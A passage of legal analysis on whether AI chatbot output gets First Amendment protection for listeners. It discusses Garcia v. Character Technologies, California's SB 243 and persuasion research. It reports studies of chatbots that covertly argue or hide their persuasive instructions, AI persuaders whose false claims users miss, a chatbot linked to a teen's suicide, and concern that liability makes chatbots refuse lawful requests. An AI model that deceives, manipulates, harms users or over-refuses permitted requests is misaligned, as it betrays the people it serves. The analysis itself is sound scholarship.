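Salib concludes that a law restricting AI output should stand if the government has a genuine and legitimate reason for it. His main authority is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). Stanford had invited Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government refused him a visa under a law directed at advocates of communism. Since Mandel had no First Amendment rights, the Supreme Court considered the rights of the American professors who wanted to hear him. They lost, and the Court did not apply strict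 scrutiny. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), journalists also lost when they challenged a California rule that let officials refuse face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners.

Sunstein thinks *Kleindienst* was really about immigration, where Congress has unusual power. Salib replies with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the government tried to deport a union organizer over his links to communism. The organizer was already in the country, so he had free speech rights, and he won. Salib thinks the speaker's rights explain the different outcomes. But the government was only refusing a visa in *Kleindienst*, whereas in *Bridges* it was trying to expel a resident. *Pell* avoids the immigration issue, but it concerned prisons, where judges also tend to defer to officials.

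*Lamont* is the most awkward precedent for Salib, because the addressee won even though the foreign writers may have had no rights. Salib reads it as a privacy case, since the law made people identify themselves to the government as readers of communist material. The majority's concern about deterring readers supports that reading, but Justice Brennan's concurrence does not.

Norton's premises show that listeners have an interest, but not how strong their right is or which level of scrutiny should protect it. They do give a reason to worry about how much Salib's test depends on one judge's reading of officials' motives. The law in *Kleindienst* singled out one political viewpoint, and it survived. Suppose Congress barred chatbots from defending communism and said that its purpose was national security. Sunstein would strike the law down for discriminating by viewpoint. Under Salib's test,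 the result would depend on whether a judge believed the stated purpose.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court in Florida considered the listener's claim in 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk with AI characters, alleging that a chatbot caused her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, to kill himself. According to legal filings described in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*, he shot himself moments after receiving a message from the chatbot. Garcia's claims included product liability and wrongful death, and she also sued Google for its alleged role in developing the app.

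The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judge described the company's defense as focused on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output rather than its own right to publish it. The case thus tested an argument close to Norton's.

On May 21, 2025, Conway accepted the first half of that defense. She found that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights and, as the Free Speech Center reported, that users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech." But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage." She explained that the defendants had failed to "articulate why words strung together by" a large language model are speech, according to Legal Newsline. She dismissed the claim for intentional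 infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others proceed, including claims against Google.

In the ruling described in Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the judge said that the defendants had not yet explained why the chatbot's output was speech. She did not hold that it could never be speech, and the defense did not depend on the chatbot having rights, so the title makes the ruling sound broader than it was. Norton's premises about what users gain from such output could have supplied part of an explanation, but not the human speaker whom Atkinson and colleagues consider essential.

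Supporters of protection criticized the order. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said the order "misses the mark." Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, supported the request. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called the judge's analysis "cursory" and argued that the First Amendment must protect AI output as it does expression made with any other tool.

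The parties settled in January 2026 on confidential terms, so the case produced no final judgment on the question. An order from one district judge doesn't bind other courts, and an order on a motion to dismiss carries less weight than a decision after trial. The company was also asserting its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, and Sewell Setzer was one of those users. The ruling didn't explore this uncomfortable feature of the defense.

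## Why the same interests support regulating AI output

A chatbot can both help and harm the people who read its answers. In her 2018 essay, Norton argues that if free speech law exists mainly for listeners, it should sometimes protect AI output and sometimes let the government regulate it.

### What cheap speech costs listeners

Norton first argues that machines make speech plentiful and easy to produce. She quotes the law professor Tim Wu, who argues that listeners' attention is now scarce, while speech no longer is. Someone who wants to suppress an idea can therefore bury it under other speech instead of banning it. Wu's example is China, where researchers found that the government was more interested in distracting people than in removing forbidden material. Norton adds the example of Russian bots that spread propaganda during the 2016 US election.

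Listeners' interests also conflict with one another. The targets of internet trolls find the abuse worthless or frightening, while other trolls enjoy it because it upsets the targets. A court can't settle such a dispute just by siding with listeners, because it has to choose which listeners to favor. This conflict is a problem for Collins and Skover's test, under which speech qualifies if its receiver finds it useful.

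Norton would let the government protect listeners from "coercion, deception, and discrimination." A rental company's chatbot would discriminate, for example, if it offered viewings only to white applicants. The three tools she later described cover lies, secrets and coercion, but not discrimination.

Flooding does not quite fit any of these harms. Ten thousand accurate posts can make everything else hard to find without deceiving or coercing anyone. Norton does not propose a limit on volume, and she accepts that markets, social norms or the design of technology may sometimes protect listeners better than law does.

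### Disclosing that a machine wrote it

Norton's one specific proposal is that the First Amendment should allow laws requiring truthful disclosure that a message comes from a machine. People use a message's source to judge its quality and credibility, so hiding the source usually helps the speaker and harms the listener.

Norton compares this to campaign disclosure laws that the Supreme Court has upheld. In *Citizens United*, the Court said these laws help voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages." The comparison matters because the laws apply within public discourse, where Norton's general theory allows little regulation.

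Norton makes an exception for some anonymous speakers, such as whistleblowers who reasonably fear retaliation, because their anonymity lets the public hear things it would otherwise miss. Requiring a label on AI-generated text threatens these speakers very little. A nurse who uses a chatbot to write up her hospital's misconduct can disclose that she used it without giving her name.

Campaign disclosure tells voters who is behind a message, and so whose interests it may serve, but a label that only identifies a speaker as AI doesn't. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how much this difference matters. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Some participants saw no notice, some saw a prominent AI label, and others saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the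 position it would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

Support for the policy rose by about the same amount with no notice (12.6 points on a 100-point scale) as with the label (13.1 points), but by only 6.3 points among people who had seen the instructions. The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98 percent of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI.

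A label is more informative to people who would otherwise mistake the machine for a person, but it may not make them more careful. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. Earlier research that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite found that people were persuaded to a similar degree whichever they believed, so the effect may not be general.

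Norton wants listeners to know the source and doesn't claim they should resist it, so these results don't refute her. But they suggest her campaign finance analogy better supports a different law, one requiring chatbots to reveal their sponsor and purpose. Such a law would be harder on anonymous speakers, because naming the sponsor could expose the whistleblower.

### Manipulation without lies or threats

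Norton's *Manipulation and the First Amendment* (2021) draws on the work of ethicists to argue that manipulation does a kind of harm that coercion and deception don't. In *Online Manipulation* (2018), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum identify this harm as the subversion of a person's power to decide.

A lender coerces a borrower if it threatens to ruin him unless he signs, and deceives him if it misstates the interest rate. Now suppose its app detects when he is tired and upset, and offers him a loan at that moment on accurately stated terms. He has the facts and can refuse, but the lender has bypassed his judgment. Norton thinks the government's interest in preventing this is strong enough to justify suitably tailored laws. Tailoring them will be difficult because ordinary advertising also appeals to people's moods.

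Some of what the lender does may not be speech. Norton takes seriously the argument that data collection and the use of algorithms are conduct that the First Amendment doesn't cover. On this view, a state could forbid the lender to track borrowers' moods without regulating the content of its offer.

An early draft of California's companion chatbot law took a similar approach. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. This rule looks like a regulation of conduct when the reward is a digital badge, but it regulates words when the reward is an affectionate sentence.

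Norton asks what the government could still do if courts treat manipulative design as speech rather than conduct. When a company is selling something, her listener-centered approach points toward the rules on advertising. A court that treated manipulation like deception could let the state ban it outright under the first step of the *Central Hudson* test. Otherwise, the state would have to show a substantial interest and a rule that reasonably fits it. The argument is much weaker outside commerce, where courts would more likely apply strict scrutiny.

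In late 2025, Norton's CV also listed, as a work in progress, an essay on human-centered principles for generative AI and the First Amendment.

### How much of an advantage do chatbots have?

Persuasion alone is not a harm in Norton's theory. Simon (2026) says in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Someone who changes her mind after hearing good reasons has exercised her autonomy, whether the reasons came from a person or a machine. Evidence that AI persuades well therefore supports regulation only if it also shows that speakers have an advantage they can use to deceive, coerce or manipulate.

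The best evidence that AI has a persuasive advantage over people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems and human persuaders held text conversations with members of the public. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the policy issues and were paid to research them. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI raised over three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

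Most of AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. So Norton's worry about cheap speech applies within a single conversation as well as across the internet.

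Listeners also had trouble noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. This resembles the information advantage in Norton's second condition. But the conversations were about public policy, where her first condition and *Alvarez* both make it hard to defend a ban on false statements.

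AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that hidden influence was much weaker than open argument. In a field experiment, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

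The method that hid its purpose, and so most resembles manipulation, had far less effect than the method Norton has no reason to regulate. A state defending a ban on covert political persuasion would therefore struggle to use this study to prove the ban is urgently needed. The study is less relevant to companion chatbots, which may influence users through attachment rather than arguments about economic policy.

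Velez and colleagues also point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. A user can close the window, whereas the warehouse worker can't easily walk away from her manager. For most users, then, the chatbot's advantage is information, not power. A lonely person who depends on a companion chatbot may be an exception.

### California's companion chatbot law

California has regulated companion chatbots directly through the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) (SB 243), which the governor approved on October 13, 2025. According to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations.

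If a chatbot would lead a reasonable person to believe that she is talking to a human, the California Legislature's central disclosure rule requires a clear notice that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human." Companies must also maintain a protocol for preventing suicide-related content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The Legislature's analysis lists further duties toward users a company knows are minors, including reminding them at least every three hours to take a break.

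The notice satisfies Norton's condition about unequal information because the company knows its product is a machine, and the rule applies only where users might reasonably think otherwise. The notice is also an ordinary use of her disclosure tool, since whether a human is writing is a checkable fact.

Her condition about public discourse is harder to apply, because one chatbot may sell a subscription, advise on a medicine and explain a ballot measure within ten minutes. The sales pitch is commercial speech. The medical advice concerns one person's situation and so falls outside public discourse, although after *Chiles* a state would have trouble dictating the viewpoint of that advice. The ballot explanation reaches one user at a time, but the same system may give similar explanations to millions of voters, reaching a wide audience as a newspaper does.

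A court would therefore have to look at the particular exchange and at what the law demands, rather than ask whether the chatbot as a whole takes part in public discourse. California's notice largely avoids the difficulty of deciding which exchanges count as public discourse, because the notice is the same whatever the topic and because courts accept some disclosure of sources even in politics. A ban on misleading answers would raise that difficulty directly.

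SB 243's scope doesn't match existing doctrine very well. According to Skadden, the law excludes chatbots used solely for customer service, although courts most readily accept compelled disclosure in conversations about a purchase. The legislature was evidently more concerned about emotional dependence, which fits Norton's emphasis on whether listeners can protect themselves by leaving.

Norton's theory gives less support to the other duties. A reminder to take a break is advice rather than a fact the company has concealed. A crisis referral contains useful information, but the main reason for requiring it is to keep people alive. That is an excellent reason for a law, but it has little to do with correcting an imbalance between speaker and listener.

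### Barthold's case against these laws

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, thinks the listener's right to receive information defeats most laws of this kind. He relies partly on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book. The Court reasoned that a bookseller who is responsible for the contents of every book will stock fewer of them, leaving the public with fewer to buy. Barthold argues that a company facing penalties for its chatbot's answers will likewise make the chatbot refuse lawful requests. This objection is difficult for Norton because, like her own theory, it appeals to the interests of listeners.

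He takes some examples from SB 243. Because users can sue over violations, he expects companies to send crisis referrals at odd moments to protect themselves. He also thinks the suicide provisions will encourage chatbots to end conversations with people in distress, which could be dangerous. He concedes that a required referral might survive strict scrutiny, and he would let the conversation continue after it. He thinks the reminder to take a break makes the company express the government's opinion.

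He also objects that rules for minors push companies to verify everyone's age, which burdens adults. SB 243 raises this problem less than some other proposals do, because its rules on minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor.

Barthold would limit the lower standard of scrutiny for disclosure requirements to commercial transactions and the prevention of deception. He argues that a chatbot's answers, like a newspaper's opinion columns, don't become commercial speech just because people pay for them. He would therefore apply strict scrutiny to mandatory chatbot notices, and he calls a Florida bill requiring hourly notices to minors "infantilizing overkill."

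Yet he allows that a state could conceivably forbid chatbots from falsely claiming to be human, and he would accept a ban on false claims to hold a professional license. His disagreement with Norton about California's notice is therefore narrower than his general argument suggests. They disagree about whether a state may require a true statement or only forbid a false one. This matters because a chatbot with a human name, a photograph and realistic typing delays can mislead people without saying it is human.

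Barthold's argument is stronger against bans than against notices, since a notice takes nothing away from the user. But *Riley*, the fundraisers' case, shows that the government can't always compel people to disclose information, even if it is true and useful. Barthold also trusts people to weigh what they hear. The finding that listeners rarely noticed false claims weakens that assumption, but it doesn't show that officials would judge the claims more honestly.

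### Cheong's case for regulation

*Conversational AI and Human-Centered First Amendment* (Cheong, 2026) also centers on the user but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Cheong's goal is to protect users' cognitive freedom, roughly their freedom to form their own ideas. Princeton CITP's *Balancing Free Speech & Safety* (2025) summarizes an earlier version of the argument: when the Supreme Court has recognized the speech rights of institutions, it has almost always done so to protect the public they serve, such as students or library patrons.

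Cheong argues that First Amendment coverage should depend on what kind of institution a chatbot company is, not on how much it controls its chatbot's output. If control were the test, a company's constitutional rights would change whenever its engineering did, because it can describe almost any safety filter as an editorial choice. Some institutions exist to promote convictions, some are communities whose members choose one another, and others manage discussion without a particular viewpoint of their own. Cheong places most chatbot companies in the last group and concludes that laws requiring transparency and harm mitigation don't burden their expressive freedom.

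This would spare courts from sorting each exchange into sales, advice or politics, which Norton's conditions seem to require. But it depends on a classification that companies would contest. Barthold cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court upheld parade organizers' right to exclude a gay group even though they let almost anyone else march. In his reading, an organizer that combines many voices has full First Amendment protection even if it has no single message of its own.

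Under Cheong's categories, a company might also gain protection by adopting a viewpoint. Suppose one firm sells a general companion chatbot and another sells one that promotes a religion, and both pressure lonely users to keep talking. The religious firm could have a stronger defense. Norton's approach gives less reason to treat the firms differently, because their users face the same pressure.

"Harm mitigation" would also permit more regulation than Norton's tools do. Requiring a notice that a chatbot is a machine gives users information, but a legislature could also classify unpopular medical opinions as a harm and require chatbots to withhold them. Such a law would restrict the cognitive freedom that Cheong wants to protect, so a court would still need some way to distinguish it from a notice requirement.
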